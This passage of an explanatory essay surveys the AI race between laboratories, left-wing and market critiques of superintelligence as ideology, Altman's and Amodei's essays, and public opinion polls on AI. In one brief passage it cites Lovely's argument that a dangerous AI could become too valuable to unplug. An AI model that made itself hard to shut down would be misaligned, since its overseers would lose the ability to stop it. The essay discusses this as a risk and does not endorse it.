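OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had suggested one a week earlier. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models* that Pachocki wanted to use perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. Lower perplexity means better prediction. If a model gives the next word a probability of one half and the word after it one eighth, its perplexity over those two words is 4, the same as if it were choosing among four equally likely words each time.

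Jared Kaplan, a co-founder of Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He published Anthropic's own figures and offered to collaborate, but argued that perplexity misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. A limit on perplexity would also push laboratories towards improvements it doesn't capture, such as those from reinforcement learning. This method trains a model by rewarding it for completing tasks, and can make it a much better agent without improving its predictions of text.

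Sharing figures has another drawback. To check that its rivals are keeping an agreement, a laboratory must know roughly how capable their models are. But in the race model, that same knowledge makes things worse if there is no agreement or the agreement breaks down.

The American government has asked for less than OpenAI proposed. Under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026). Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by the end of January. Auditors could eventually check compliance with a limit on capability, but the commitments are voluntary and none of the six companies is Chinese.

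### Whether a careful company has to stay in front

The laboratories justify racing by arguing that somebody will build superintelligence anyway, so a careful company should be among the first. Anthropic argues that responsible developers who fell behind would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. The argument has some force, since a laboratory can't study the newest models without access to them, and governments and competitors may pay more attention to a leader.

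But every competitor can use the argument. OpenAI's founders used it about Google. Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff founded in 2021, now uses it about its own rivals, and Musk started xAI in 2023 despite his warnings. Aguirre observes that each company or country in the race believes it would be the best steward of the power it seeks. They can't all be right, and in most versions of the race model each new team adds to the danger, however good its intentions.

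The model can also be used to test Anthropic's claim that pausing alone might make the world less safe. If one of the two teams that ended up with a 50 per cent chance of disaster makes a binding promise to take full precautions, the other no longer has to cut its own precautions as far to stay ahead. Its best choice is to take precautions of about 0.82, and it then wins two thirds of the time. The chance of disaster falls to about 12 per cent. Even the team that made the promise benefits, as its expected payoff rises from 0.25 to 0.33.

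With five teams, the promise lowers the chance of disaster only from 80 to 75 per cent, because the other four keep racing one another and settle at a precaution level of about 0.25. The careful team almost never wins. Anthropic's argument is therefore much stronger in a crowded race than in a contest between two companies, provided that its rivals would have believed its promise. They had little reason to believe it, because it contained an escape clause.

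When many developers are competing, a rule that binds them all would do far more than one developer's restraint. Anthropic accepts this in its policy and recommends that third parties judge the safety of all the leading developers, under standards that countries try to harmonise. Williams and Freund think that, by its own logic, the company should push harder for such rules.

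## The charge that superintelligence is an ideology

The laboratories defend their race to build superintelligence by saying that somebody will build it anyway. Several critics regard this belief as part of an ideology, meaning a set of ideas that makes an arrangement look natural or unavoidable when it benefits some people at others' expense.

An ideology in this sense may still contain true claims, so a critic has to examine the reasons for it as well as who benefits. In 1837 the economist Nassau Senior warned the British government that cotton mills earned their whole profit in the last hour of the day, and that a shorter day would ruin them. His theory suited the mill owners, but it was wrong because he failed to account for a mill buying less cotton when it runs for fewer hours. Parliament limited women and young people to ten hours a day in 1847, and the industry kept growing.

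### AGI-ism and the market

In *The True Threat of Artificial Intelligence*, published in The New York Times, the technology critic Evgeny Morozov (2023) used the name "AGI-ism" for the belief that AGI is inevitable, that a safe version would benefit everyone, and that there is no better way to solve humanity's problems. He considers it an offspring of both Margaret Thatcher's slogan that there is no alternative to the market and neoliberalism, the politics of privatisation, deregulation and free trade. He argues that it shares three of neoliberalism's biases.

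The market bias is the assumption that private companies outperform public services. Morozov's example is Uber, which offered rides so cheap that some passengers used them instead of buses. Investors covered billions of dollars of losses because they expected self-driving cars to eliminate drivers' wages. The cars didn't arrive, the investors wanted a return, and fares went up. He expects AGI companies to offer hospitals and welfare offices subsidized services, then raise prices steeply. So far, AI only partly fits this pattern. Anthropic's computing costs have fallen sharply as a share of its revenue, and many of its customers can leave whenever they like, though leaving would be harder for a hospital that had already dismissed its clerks.

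The adaptation bias is a preference for helping people cope with a problem rather than removing it. In 2017 a Chicago venture offered passengers rewards for avoiding rush hour, which is easier than funding more trains. AI could equally help a city plan the extra trains, so this bias depends on who commissions the work and what they ask for.

The efficiency bias puts measurable output ahead of everything else an institution is for. A university's other departments may subsidise a Renaissance history class that attracts only a handful of students. Morozov fears that an AGI sent to "fix" the university would never discover why the class matters, since annual reports seldom mention it. But language models are trained on plenty of defences of small history classes, so an AGI that cut the class would more likely be following an instruction to improve the accounts than acting out of ignorance. The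 same instruction would lead a human consultant to cut it too.

Morozov traces this bias to Ronald Coase's article *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), which in his telling urges polluters and their victims to bargain instead of going to court. Coase's narrower argument was that if bargaining cost nothing, the two sides would reach the same efficient result whichever of them had the law on its side. In the example of the chemical factory, each sale earns the owner $20 and does $50 of damage to the neighbours. If the neighbours have a right to clean air, the owner can't afford to buy it from them, so he stops. If he has a right to pollute, they gain by paying him between $20 and $50 per sale to stop. Both outcomes are efficient, but in the second the victims pay the polluter. The example is better support than Morozov's own summary for his complaint that efficiency can crowd out justice. Coase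 also stressed that bargaining is usually costly, which makes the law important.

The economist Dean Baker replied to Morozov from the left in *New York Times Demands Caricatures in Talking About AI*. He rejects the choice between market and government, because governments write the rules for markets. The American government paid Moderna nearly $1 billion to develop a Covid vaccine and let the company keep control of it, which by Baker's count created at least five billionaires. It could have paid the same company on the condition that anyone could use the technology. Both contracts are capitalist, but the open one leads to much less inequality. Baker suggests funding open AI research this way, ending patents on AI and making developers liable for harm even when a customer misuses the product. He also denies that the American economy is organised for efficiency. Its investors trade about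 $40 trillion of shares a year, and he doubts they would allocate capital any worse if they traded half as much.

Baker shows that many kinds of market are possible, which weakens the slogan that there is no alternative. But open research would probably lower the price of a vaccine more than that of the best AI. Other factories can make a vaccine once its recipe is public. The leading AI companies depend more on computing power and secrecy than on patents. Anthropic's sales have kept growing even though people can already download models that are only some months behind those of the leading companies.

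On the free-market site Econlib, Walter Donway complains that Morozov's real target is capitalism, and that a few recent disappointments such as Uber are a poor sample of its record. He points out that private enterprise has provided transport, medicines and the best food supply in history. He adds that no company has the power to force its technology on a public institution. That is true, but Morozov was worried about dependence, which can develop without force. Donway also says he has seen no particular evidence that the people who make and sell AI are more neoliberal than other businesspeople.

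### What technology leaders believe

In a study published in the American Journal of Political Science in 2019, David Broockman, Gregory Ferenstein and Neil Malhotra surveyed more than 600 founders and heads of technology companies and compared them with other groups, including campaign donors. The entrepreneurs favoured redistribution, free trade and liberal social policies but took a conservative view of regulation. This combination was rare among other wealthy Americans.

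Donway is therefore wrong if he means that technology entrepreneurs think like everybody else in business. Morozov is just as wrong if he means that they are Thatcher's heirs, because they want higher taxes to pay for social programmes and so have accepted an important alternative to the market. They do share her dislike of regulation.

Hilke Brockmann, Wiebke Drews and John Torpey studied a richer group in *A class for itself?* (PLOS ONE, 2021). They started from Forbes's list of the 100 richest people in technology and used software to count words in nearly 50,000 tweets from the 30 whose verified accounts they could use. The technologists' tweets expressed a more meritocratic worldview than those of ordinary American users. They also promised to make the world a better place, though no more than other extremely rich people. Their attitude to democracy was contradictory. Brockmann and her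 colleagues concluded that the technologists may be a "class for itself", Marx's term for a class that has become conscious of its common interests.

Rich people's tweets are partly advertising, and word counts can miss sarcasm. Both studies also predate the AI boom and the support Musk and Andreessen gave Donald Trump. More importantly, neither tested beliefs about superintelligence. They show that technology leaders had a distinctive mix of political views, but not that these views shaped their picture of AI.

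Prominent technologists disagree about the future of humanity. Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, has reportedly dismissed efforts to protect human consciousness from AI as "speciesist". Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, has said that we should not resist succession by machines. Musk has warned for a decade against the outcome that Page and Sutton accept.

### Seven movements and the shadow of eugenics

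The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres think such people belong to one family even when they quarrel. They coined the acronym TESCREAL because, as Torres explained in Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, the story of AGI otherwise needs a long string of polysyllabic words. The letters stand for:

- Transhumanism, which aims to enhance human bodies and minds radically through technology
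- Extropianism, the movement around Max More
- Singularitarianism, the expectation that people will create superhuman intelligence fairly soon
- Cosmism, which in its modern form looks forward to a life among the stars for humans and their successors
- Rationalism, the community that grew up around Yudkowsky and tries to reason better
- Effective altruism, which uses evidence to do as much good as possible
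- Longtermism, the view that our effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics

According to *The TESCREAL Bundle* (Jaiswal, 2025), Gebru and Torres (2024) based their argument in the journal *First Monday* on leading figures' own writings, investigative reporting about money and organisations, and histories of eugenics. Francis Galton and his followers wanted people they considered fit to have more children and people they considered unfit to have none. In the 1990s, genetic engineering revived the hope of improving human beings, now within a single generation. Gebru and Torres treat the seven movements as examples of this second wave because eugenicists developed transhumanism and the other six are closely tied to it. They also find in all seven the same promise of paradise, threat of doom and preoccupation with IQ. Current and former billionaires have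 put tens of billions of dollars into the movements, and Gebru and Torres believe this money has driven much of the work on AGI.

Part of the history is accurate. The biologist Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism" in 1957, became president of Britain's Eugenics Society two years later. But eugenicists also built much of modern statistics. Ronald Fisher, whose theorem e/acc's founders borrowed, was a lifelong eugenicist, and Galton introduced correlation, which scientists still use despite its origins.

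Gebru and Torres don't rely only on the movement's ancestry. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, from DAIR, the research institute Gebru founded, states their view that racism, sexism and other discriminatory attitudes remain widespread in the movement to build AGI and result in systems that harm marginalised groups. This claim avoids the genetic fallacy because it is about living people and their products. Their evidence for the attitudes includes offensive statements by well-known figures. Those statements are a fair reason to criticise the people who made them, but a collection of the worst remarks can't show how common an attitude is. Measuring that would take a survey of people working on AGI and of a comparison group, such as biologists or bankers.

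A survey could also test whether the beliefs in the bundle go together. Suppose that 30 per cent of AI researchers are transhumanists and 30 per cent are longtermists. If the two beliefs were independent, about 9 per cent would hold both. A figure of 25 per cent would be good evidence that they go together. Galton's correlation would be the natural way to measure the association.

James Hughes, who directs the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies, and Eli Sennesh, a researcher at Vanderbilt University, replied in 2023 with *Conspiracy Theories, Left Futurism, and the Attack on TESCREAL*. They called the TESCREAL idea a left-wing conspiracy theory that lumps together philosophies with mutually exclusive tenets. Hughes has a stake in the dispute, since he is a transhumanist and founded his institute with Bostrom. But transhumanism does have a left wing. J. B. S. Haldane and J. D.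 Bernal, British scientists whose essays of the 1920s helped to inspire it, were or became communists. Bell and Taillandier's *Cosmos-Politanism* also describes various political forms of transhumanism since the early twentieth century. In 2025 Hughes and Sennesh were still arguing for a different futurism, on Bungacast's *Are We Living in Fast Times*, where they also discussed the limits of the "bourgeois" kind.

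Other replies concern the label. Mindplex Magazine's *Against Contractionism* objects that it lets critics blame people who hold one of the beliefs it covers for the worst behaviour of people who hold another. Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, remarked that he had "never in my life met a cosmist". *Exploring the Anti-TESCREAL Ideology* applies the critics' own method to them, tracing their talk of secular religion to Christian arguments about the end of the world. Both sides' theories have doubtful ancestors, but that does not refute either side.

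The essayist Ozy Brennan concedes more in *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, accepting that Yudkowsky and Andreessen, who disagree about almost everything, share assumptions that outsiders may not notice. Both believe that human minds aren't unique, that the future will soon become very strange, that AI is among the technologies that matter most, and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. Brennan compares them to Republicans and Democrats, who would look remarkably alike to a medieval peasant because both expect to choose their rulers by voting. But the peasant would be wrong to infer from this how any particular American votes, and Brennan thinks Torres makes a similar mistake by treating people who accept one of the ideas as if they accepted them all.

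Brennan adds that the real dispute is about facts. Whatever people think of longtermism, they will worry about AI if they expect it to kill everybody within 30 years, and more about the climate if they don't.

This is right for large risks but not for tiny ones. If a project cuts the chance of human extinction by one in a million, it saves an average of 8,000 of the eight billion people alive today, which is an excellent result even without counting future people. If it cuts the chance by only one in a trillion, it saves an average of 0.008 of a living person. But if we also count 10¹⁶ future people, a number Bostrom has used, the same project is worth 10,000 lives. Whether it deserves any money then depends almost entirely on whether we should count future people. Brennan points out that longtermists generally treat such results as paradoxes to solve, and that most people worried about AI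 think the risk is large. Torres fears that a believer who did follow the arithmetic would sacrifice living people for the sake of future ones.

The most useful argument in Gebru and Torres's paper, which doesn't depend on its claims about eugenics, is that nobody can properly test a system meant to do everything, because a test needs a definite purpose. Engineers can check a bridge against the heaviest traffic it will carry. A general-purpose AI has no such specification, so its makers can only try a sample of tasks and hope that the rest are similar. Such tests can still catch serious faults, as when OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, but a model that passes may fail at something nobody thought to try. Gebru and Torres therefore recommend building well-defined systems with limited purposes. Drexler, whom they would hardly count as an ally, started from an opposing position but proposed a similar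 design, a collection of bounded services.

### Capital that no longer needs workers

Marxist critics put less weight on what technology leaders believe. They argue that a company has to replace workers with machines when its competitors do, whatever its founder thinks about superintelligence.

The most developed account is *Inhuman Power* (2019), by Nick Dyer-Witheford, Atle Mikkola Kjøsen and James Steinhoff. Khreiche (2020), in *Book Review*, places it between two camps on the left. One camp plays AI down by pointing to the badly paid people who label data and correct the machines' mistakes. The other expects automation to free everyone from work once society takes control of it from capitalists. The book accepts that AI relies on hidden labour but argues that companies are using that labour to become independent of labour. It predicts that AI could become infrastructure for the whole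 economy, as railways and electricity did, and calls it "the means of cognition".

This prospect is a problem for Marx's theory, in which only human labour adds new value. Suppose a weaver turns yarn into cloth worth £5 more than the materials and the wear on the loom, and receives £3 in wages, leaving £2 for the owner. The loom adds only its own cost, spread over the cloth it makes. If machines did all the work, there would be no weaver to underpay and, in Marx's theory, no profit. Dyer-Witheford and his colleagues question whether only humans can add new value. If AGI could do so too, humanity would be "outdated hardware" and capitalism could continue without us.

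Most economists reject Marx's theory of value, so the puzzle doesn't arise for them. In the standard growth models, the owner of a fully automatic factory earns a return as long as machines are scarce. The book's argument about power is more widely useful. Railway workers can win a pay rise by stopping the trains, but not if the trains run without them. Dyer-Witheford told Justie, in *The Rise of AI-Capitalism*, that the problem may be powerlessness more than joblessness. He expects people to go on working, in jobs that matter less and less to production and profit. He compares the process to a centuries-long reversal of early capitalism, which drove peasants off the land and into factories.

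Dyer-Witheford recommends refusal, such as strikes by gig workers and protests against surveillance, to gain time to bring AI under collective control. Refusal is most effective while companies still need the people who refuse. He says that period is ending, which is a reason to act early but also to doubt that strikes alone would be enough.

In *The Singularity Is Here* (2009), the American critic Steven Shaviro used Marxism to read Kurzweil's Singularity as a fantasy of finance. Marx summarised ordinary business as M–C–M′, in which money buys materials and labour, which produce goods that sell for more money. A lender sees only M–M′, money turning into more money, because the work happens out of sight. In Shaviro's reading, intelligence in the Singularity multiplies itself as money appears to, and leaves bodies and labour behind. He discussed the Singularity alongside Stross's novel *Accelerando*,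 in which companies evolve into minds whose economy humans can't understand.

The comparison with capitalism helps explain why endless growth seems so natural to investors. It explains the origin of the idea less convincingly, since Good needed only the premise that designing machines is an intellectual activity. The companies of 2026 also act as if intelligence depends on physical resources, and have promised hundreds of billions of dollars for chips, buildings and electricity.

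### An argument that ends arguments

Critics who write about policy care most about how the idea of superintelligence affects debate. The AI Now Institute, a research group that campaigns against the power of technology companies, calls AGI "the argument to end all other arguments". Its example is Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, who has said that people aren't organised to solve climate change, so the world should build more data centres and let AI solve it. People who made such promises about older technologies had to explain how the technology would help, but those who make them about AGI don't, because by definition AGI could do whatever the task required.

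If the promised benefit is big enough to justify any number of data centres, it is also big enough to justify anything else that makes success more likely, including years of safety research or a public laboratory. Its size is therefore no reason to choose data centres over the alternatives. Schmidt would need evidence that building quickly is the better route, and that the extra emissions will do less harm than a delay.

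AI Now also doubts that AGI is near. In a 2025 survey of AI researchers, 76 per cent thought that scaling up existing methods was unlikely to produce it. The institute also points to the Strategic Computing Initiative of the 1980s, on which the American government spent $1 billion with little result. These are reasonable grounds for caution about when AGI will arrive. But AI Now's further claim, that AI can only compress and remix what people have already made, looks much weaker now that AI has helped to settle major open problems in mathematics.

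Several books and essays have extended the argument from policy to power. In the Tech Policy Press interview *Adam Becker Takes Aim at Silicon Valley Nonsense*, the science writer Adam Becker discussed the idea that whoever sets the terms of conversation about the future gains power in the present. In *More Everything Forever*, Becker (2025) argues that billionaires' obsessions with escaping death, building godlike AI and growing without limit are really about oligarchic power. He also thinks their vision of trillions of people in space is implausible, according to Science News' *Tech billionaires’ vision of an AI-dominated future is flawed*. His argument about plausibility is stronger, because physical limits apply whatever the billionaires want. The argument about power does not easily explain Yudkowsky, whose ideas open the book, as Farrell (2025) notes in a review. Yudkowsky promises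 a glorious future to those who get AI right, but he also wants to stop the billionaires from building it.

In *Empire of AI* (2025), the journalist Karen Hao compares OpenAI and its rivals to colonial empires because the companies take writers' and artists' work without asking, use cheap labour abroad, and say that they must expand before a worse empire does. In this comparison, AGI is their civilising mission. Hao's evidence is more concrete than most in this literature. It includes the case of Kenyan workers, some paid less than $2 an hour, who read descriptions of violence and sexual abuse so that OpenAI could filter out such material. Their treatment would be just as bad if AGI were five years away or impossible. The comparison with empire mainly helps to explain how a company's staff can know about this harm and still believe that they are doing good.

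In *The Politics of Superintelligence*, published by Noema in December 2025, James O'Sullivan argues that prophecies about future machines give authority to the people who build them and draw attention away from the automated systems that already affect people's lives. Questions about who should control AI then look like technical problems for its makers to solve.

By 2026 critics were using harsher language. Hart-Landsberg (2026), in *Tech Billionaires, the AI Threat, and Resistance*, describes Silicon Valley's oligarchs as converts to transhumanist ideologies that put individualism and technology above everything else. Maréchal (2026), in *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know*, calls them a cult. She says that SpaceX's pitch to investors depends on the imminent arrival of sentient, all-knowing and all-powerful beings, and that believers hope to upload their minds and merge with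 these beings. In her view, policymakers accept AI's overwhelming importance as fact while politely ignoring the stranger beliefs behind that idea.

It is fair to ask what powerful people believe, and some of them do hope for what Maréchal describes. But mind uploading is only loosely connected to SpaceX's share price. SpaceX's $26.5 trillion estimate for AI is a claim about markets, and an investor could accept it while thinking mind uploading is nonsense. Policymakers can also have ordinary reasons for thinking AI is important, such as its effect on programmers' work. If they took the idea from a cult and then confirmed it for themselves, its origin no longer affects whether it is true.

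### Whether talk of extinction crowds out other harms

Many of these critics make the testable claim that warnings about extinction distract people from the harm AI does now, such as biased decisions, surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Gebru and Torres add that the warnings let companies pass themselves off as guardians of humanity. AI Now thinks the warnings even help sell AI, because they make it sound all-powerful.

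Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi of the University of Zurich tested the claim about distraction in a 2025 paper in the Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Some participants read news headlines about AI causing a catastrophe, while others read about its present harms or its benefits. Hoes and Gilardi then asked participants how much various risks worried them.

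The headlines about catastrophe made participants more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms, which already concerned them much more. Hoes and Gilardi had registered their plans in advance, which makes it harder to search for a convenient result afterwards. Their finding is strong evidence against the simplest form of the claim, that hearing about extinction makes the public care less about bias.

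The experiments can't show that lawmakers behave in the same way. A person filling in a questionnaire can tick "very concerned" for every risk, but a parliamentary committee with time for ten hearings has to drop one subject to add another. Companies can also lobby the committee over that choice, and the experiments didn't include lobbying. Reading a few headlines also can't reproduce years of news coverage, which might change what editors assign and what foundations fund.

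A researcher could test whether attention to extinction distracts lawmakers from harms such as bias by comparing hearings, bills and budgets before and after a burst of that attention. One such burst came in May 2023, when more than 350 executives and researchers signed a statement on extinction. If hearings on bias fell while the total stayed the same, that would support the critics. If the total rose, both subjects could gain. The European Union's AI Act at least shows that one law can cover both kinds of danger, since it restricts practices such as emotion recognition at work and also has rules for general-purpose models that pose "systemic risk". It is impossible to know what the act would have contained if nobody had mentioned extinction.

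### A socialist case for taking the risk seriously

Some writers on the left think the critics have drawn the wrong lesson from the likeness between superintelligence and capitalism. The journalist Garrison Lovely made this case in *Can Humanity Survive AI?*, the cover story of the socialist magazine Jacobin's winter 2024 issue. When his left-wing friends tell him that capitalism is the real misaligned superintelligence, Lovely replies that this isn't reassuring, because the companies they have in mind are the ones building AI.

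Lovely argues that an obedient AGI would be the worker capitalists dream of, with no wages, no breaks and no union, so companies have an enormous incentive to build it even if they think it is dangerous. Shortly before he helped found OpenAI, Altman said that AI would probably lead to the end of the world, but that in the meantime "there'll be great companies". Some people say we could simply unplug a dangerous machine. Lovely replies that by the time it could threaten humanity, it might be the most valuable thing in existence, and closing the New York Stock Exchange might be easier than unplugging it.

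Lovely thus accepts much of what Chiang says about companies, but he thinks the profit motive explains why technologists might build a dangerous machine, not just why they imagine one. He thinks the dispute between people worried about extinction and people worried about present harms obscures a more important division, between those who want to make AI more profitable and those who want to make it more human.

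One reader objected that capitalism is not the main problem. The Soviet Union built nuclear and biological weapons without a profit motive, and in 1980 it spent a larger share of its output on research and development than the United States did. In China, the state sets many of the AI industry's priorities. The philosopher David Chalmers had similarly told Lovely in an interview that socialist societies would also face strong pressure to build AGI.

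Lovely answered that a government has more to weigh than a company. AGI might bring a government growth and military strength but reduce its stability and popular support, whereas a company gains directly from cutting its wage bill and can leave the rest of society to bear the risk. He noted that the leading laboratories are all corporations. His distinction works best for governments that have to answer to their citizens. It works less well for one like the Soviet government, which blamed tainted meat for over a decade after anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and killed more than 60 people.

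## Whether the vision serves the public

A government that answers to its citizens has to decide whether superintelligence would be good for them. In the autumn of 2024, the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic each published an essay on their personal websites explaining why they think it could be. Both wrote a lot about curing disease and spreading prosperity, and almost nothing about revenue.

### The builders' case

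Altman (2024), in *The Intelligence Age*, argued that AI would keep improving with enough chips and energy, and that everyone could share in the resulting abundance. He expected it to work as a personal assistant, tailor lessons to each pupil, help with healthcare and eventually make scientific discoveries by itself, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI chief Sam Altman predicts "Intelligence Age"*. He also warned that if AI stays scarce, people may fight wars over it and it may become a tool for the rich, as heise online's *OpenAI boss predicts "age of intelligence"* reports. His remedy was cheaper computing power, which would lower the price of AI but wouldn't help everybody equally. For example, a cheap AI accountant is good for most people but not for accountants.

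Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made the more detailed case in *Machines of Loving Grace*. He imagines millions of copies of an AI that is smarter than a Nobel prizewinner in most fields and works 10 to 100 times as fast as a person. He doubts that it would transform the world in days, because cells take time to grow and even brilliant physicists can't choose between theories without data. But he thinks it would greatly speed up biology. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries, such as new ways to edit genes, that are made about once a year. The same few researchers often make several of these discoveries, and many could have been made earlier. For example, biologists knew about the bacterial system behind CRISPR in the 1980s but took another 25 years to see that it could be used to edit genes. Amodei infers that talent is in short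 supply and that AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as frequent.

He therefore expects 50 to 100 years of medical progress within five to ten years of such an AI's arrival. That would include treatments for nearly all natural infectious diseases, cures for most mental illness, a human lifespan of 150 years and a fall of 95 per cent or more in cancer. He admits these are guesses. Cancer death rates have been falling by about 2 per cent a year, and a century at that pace would reduce them by only 87 per cent.

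The medical part of the case doesn't require an equal society. Smallpox disappeared in the 1970s from countries that could never have afforded to invent a vaccine, and a patient can benefit from a cure without owning shares in the company that found it. Cancer kills nearly ten million people a year, so if Amodei is right, each year of delay would mean about nine million more deaths. However, a year's delay would save as many lives on average if it reduced the chance of human extinction by slightly more than 0.1 percentage points. The medical argument for speed therefore holds only if haste adds almost no risk of extinction.

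Amodei is less confident about poverty. His "dream scenario" is 20 per cent growth a year in developing countries, which he says would bring sub-Saharan Africa to China's current output per head in five to ten years. Output per head there is about $2,000. Ten years at that rate would raise it to about $12,400, close to China's level, but five years would raise it only to about $5,000. His growth rate is also for total output, so if the population grew by 2.5 per cent a year, output per head would reach only about $9,700 after ten years.

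He sees no strong reason to expect AI to favour democracy, since it can help censors and propagandists as much as dissidents. He wants a coalition of democracies to secure a clear lead in AI, use it to gain military superiority and share the benefits with countries that cooperate. His plan also seeks dominance, though for elected governments instead of a company.

Amodei finds work the hardest subject. He expects people to stay useful for some time, as in the weak-links models, because AI will still leave parts of most jobs to them. In the long run, he thinks, AI will be so capable and cheap that the present economic system will stop making sense. He says a universal basic income might be part of the answer. He also suggests "a capitalist economy of AI systems" that would give people resources according to what the systems judged worth rewarding. This resembles the picture that Chiang attributed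 to Silicon Valley, but Amodei offers it as one guess among several and warns that some outcomes could be exploitative.

Both men have since written more about who would benefit. In *Three Observations* (February 2025), Altman conceded that the balance of power between capital and labour could easily go wrong, and he suggested giving everyone on Earth a budget of computing power. In *The Gentle Singularity* that June, he wanted companies to solve alignment first and then make superintelligence cheap and widely available. Mowshowitz explains in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei's sequel, *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), turns from AI's benefits to its dangers. In the sequel, Amodei supports progressive taxation and says that Anthropic's co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. Unlike taxation, the pledge leaves the founders, rather than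 voters, to decide how the money is spent.

### Barkett's reading of the two essays

Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, examines how the 2024 essays give their authors authority. He treats them as attempts to create a sociotechnical imaginary, a shared and institutionally backed vision of a desirable future to be reached through technology. Sheila Jasanoff and Sang-Hyun Kim developed the concept by studying governments' plans for nuclear power in the United States and South Korea. Barkett is concerned that AI companies now do the same work without having to answer to voters. He finds four rhetorical moves in both essays:

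- **Self-exemption.** The author distances himself from hype and then makes enormous promises. Amodei says he dislikes executives who talk like prophets, and goes on to forecast the end of most disease.
- **Teleological naturalisation.** The author presents AGI as the next stage of history. Altman moves from the Stone Age to the Agricultural, Industrial and Intelligence Ages, which hides the decisions that companies and investors made along the way.
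- **Qualified acknowledgment.** The author admits a risk but quickly absorbs it into the hopeful story. Altman answers worries about jobs by remarking that nobody today wishes to be a lamplighter.
- **Implicit indispensability.** The author describes a future that nobody could reach without companies like his, while leaving out competitors, revenue and investors.

Barkett used close reading and critical discourse analysis, which looks at what a text includes and omits and how its wording frames a subject. He chose two essays of the same type, written weeks apart by the heads of rival companies. Since rivals have reasons to sound different, he infers that the similarities come partly from the position the companies share. He accepts that imitation and market pressure may also have contributed. He studied only two texts and no readers, so he calls the essays attempts to establish a vision and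 doesn't claim that they succeeded.

The second and fourth moves describe Altman's essay well. The third fits Amodei's poorly, because he leaves his doubts about democracy and the future of work unresolved. The fourth is also hard to avoid. A charity raising money for a malaria vaccine would describe a future that depends on its work, and might not mention rival charities. Barkett suggests studying other AI companies next, but only a comparison with essays by scientists, charities and officials would show whether the pattern is unique to AI companies.

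Barkett wants forums where AI companies have to appear as businesses with interests of their own. Anthropic had to do this to some extent in its prospectus, which disclosed losses, contracts and risks that Amodei's essay left out. But securities law requires a prospectus for the benefit of investors, and companies don't have to produce one for patients or office workers.

### What people expect and what they want

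Expecting superintelligence is different from wanting it. Yudkowsky expects it and campaigns to stop it, while someone with an incurable illness may long for an AI breakthrough that she thinks will never come.

*The AI expectations gap* (Sacher, Cotter and colleagues, 2026), a survey that Anthropic published in October, compared American adults' expectations of AI with those of Anthropic's staff. The team included Charles Jones, the economist who studies weak links. *2030년까지 AI의 발전 기대에 대한 차이 연구* (2026), a Korean summary of the study, reports that 10,980 adults and 1,334 employees answered mostly the same questions in August.

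| Belief or estimate | American adults | Anthropic staff |
|---|---|---|
| AI will be able to make a Nobel-level discovery by 2030 | 39% | 91% |
| AI will be able to do at least 80% of my current work by 2030 | 5% of workers | More than half |
| Average share of my working time that AI could cover by 2030 | 28% of workers' time | 75% |
| AI cuts the time a task takes to a quarter or less | 26% of those who use AI at work | 59% |
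| Median growth of American output in 2030, calculated from the answers | 5.4% | 17.1% |

The staff know more about AI than most people, but they chose to work at an AI company, and the enthusiasts among them may have been more likely to answer. The growth figures come from putting each person's answers into Anthropic's economic model, so they depend on that model too. Even the public's figure is more than twice the American economy's long-run growth rate.

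Among both the public and the staff, people who expected AI to do more of their own work also expected higher unemployment, and the link was about equally strong in each group. The two groups therefore seem to disagree more about what AI will be able to do than about what that would mean for jobs. If the public comes to share the staff's forecasts, it may also become more worried about work.

*Results from the first Anthropic Public Record* (Anthropic, 2026) reported that 48 per cent of Americans put curing diseases such as cancer among their top three hopes for AI. Help for people with disabilities was chosen by 36 per cent, and technological progress in general by only 23 per cent. Job loss was the most common fear, at 64 per cent, followed by dependence on AI for thinking, at 56 per cent. YouGov ran the online poll of 51,993 people aged 16 and over in November and December 2025, according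 to The Decoder's *Over half of Americans fear losing both their jobs*.

People can hope that AI finds a new drug and still want a doctor to prescribe it. *Americans Are Open to AI in Healthcare* (Yam, Kikuchi and Pasquini, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 3,488 American adults, conducted in June. Sixty per cent were uncomfortable with AI being used for tasks such as diagnosis and treatment, twice as many as were comfortable. Most wanted a person to review what the AI did.

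People can also expect growth from AI without looking forward to it. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey of more than 7,300 American adults, who expected AI to help the economy grow but not to create jobs. Their overall feeling about AI scored 42 out of 100, more negative than positive.

The wording of a question can affect the answer considerably. In May, Rainie and Anderson (2026), in *Human Purpose in Peril*, asked people to choose between two statements. In one, AI replaces people "in most tasks" and undermines their sense of purpose. In the other, it frees them from "most routine tasks" and helps them find greater purpose. The first was chosen by 64 per cent and the second by 36. But the statements also differ in what AI does, so someone might choose the first because she expects AI to take over more than routine work. Rainie and Anderson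 also describe their respondents both as American adults and as adult users of language models, who may be more favourable to AI than other people.

AI users have mixed feelings too. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* draws on AI-conducted interviews with Claude users in 159 countries. It found that people felt both hope and alarm more than they split into opposing camps. One Israeli lawyer saved time by having AI review contracts but feared losing the ability to read them himself.

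### The Statement on Superintelligence

In the autumn of 2025, the Future of Life Institute, the safety organisation that Musk once funded, asked 2,000 American adults whether anyone should build superintelligence, a question that none of the surveys above asked. Sixty-four per cent thought nobody should develop superhuman AI, either ever or until it was proven safe and controllable. Only 5 per cent supported fast development without regulation.

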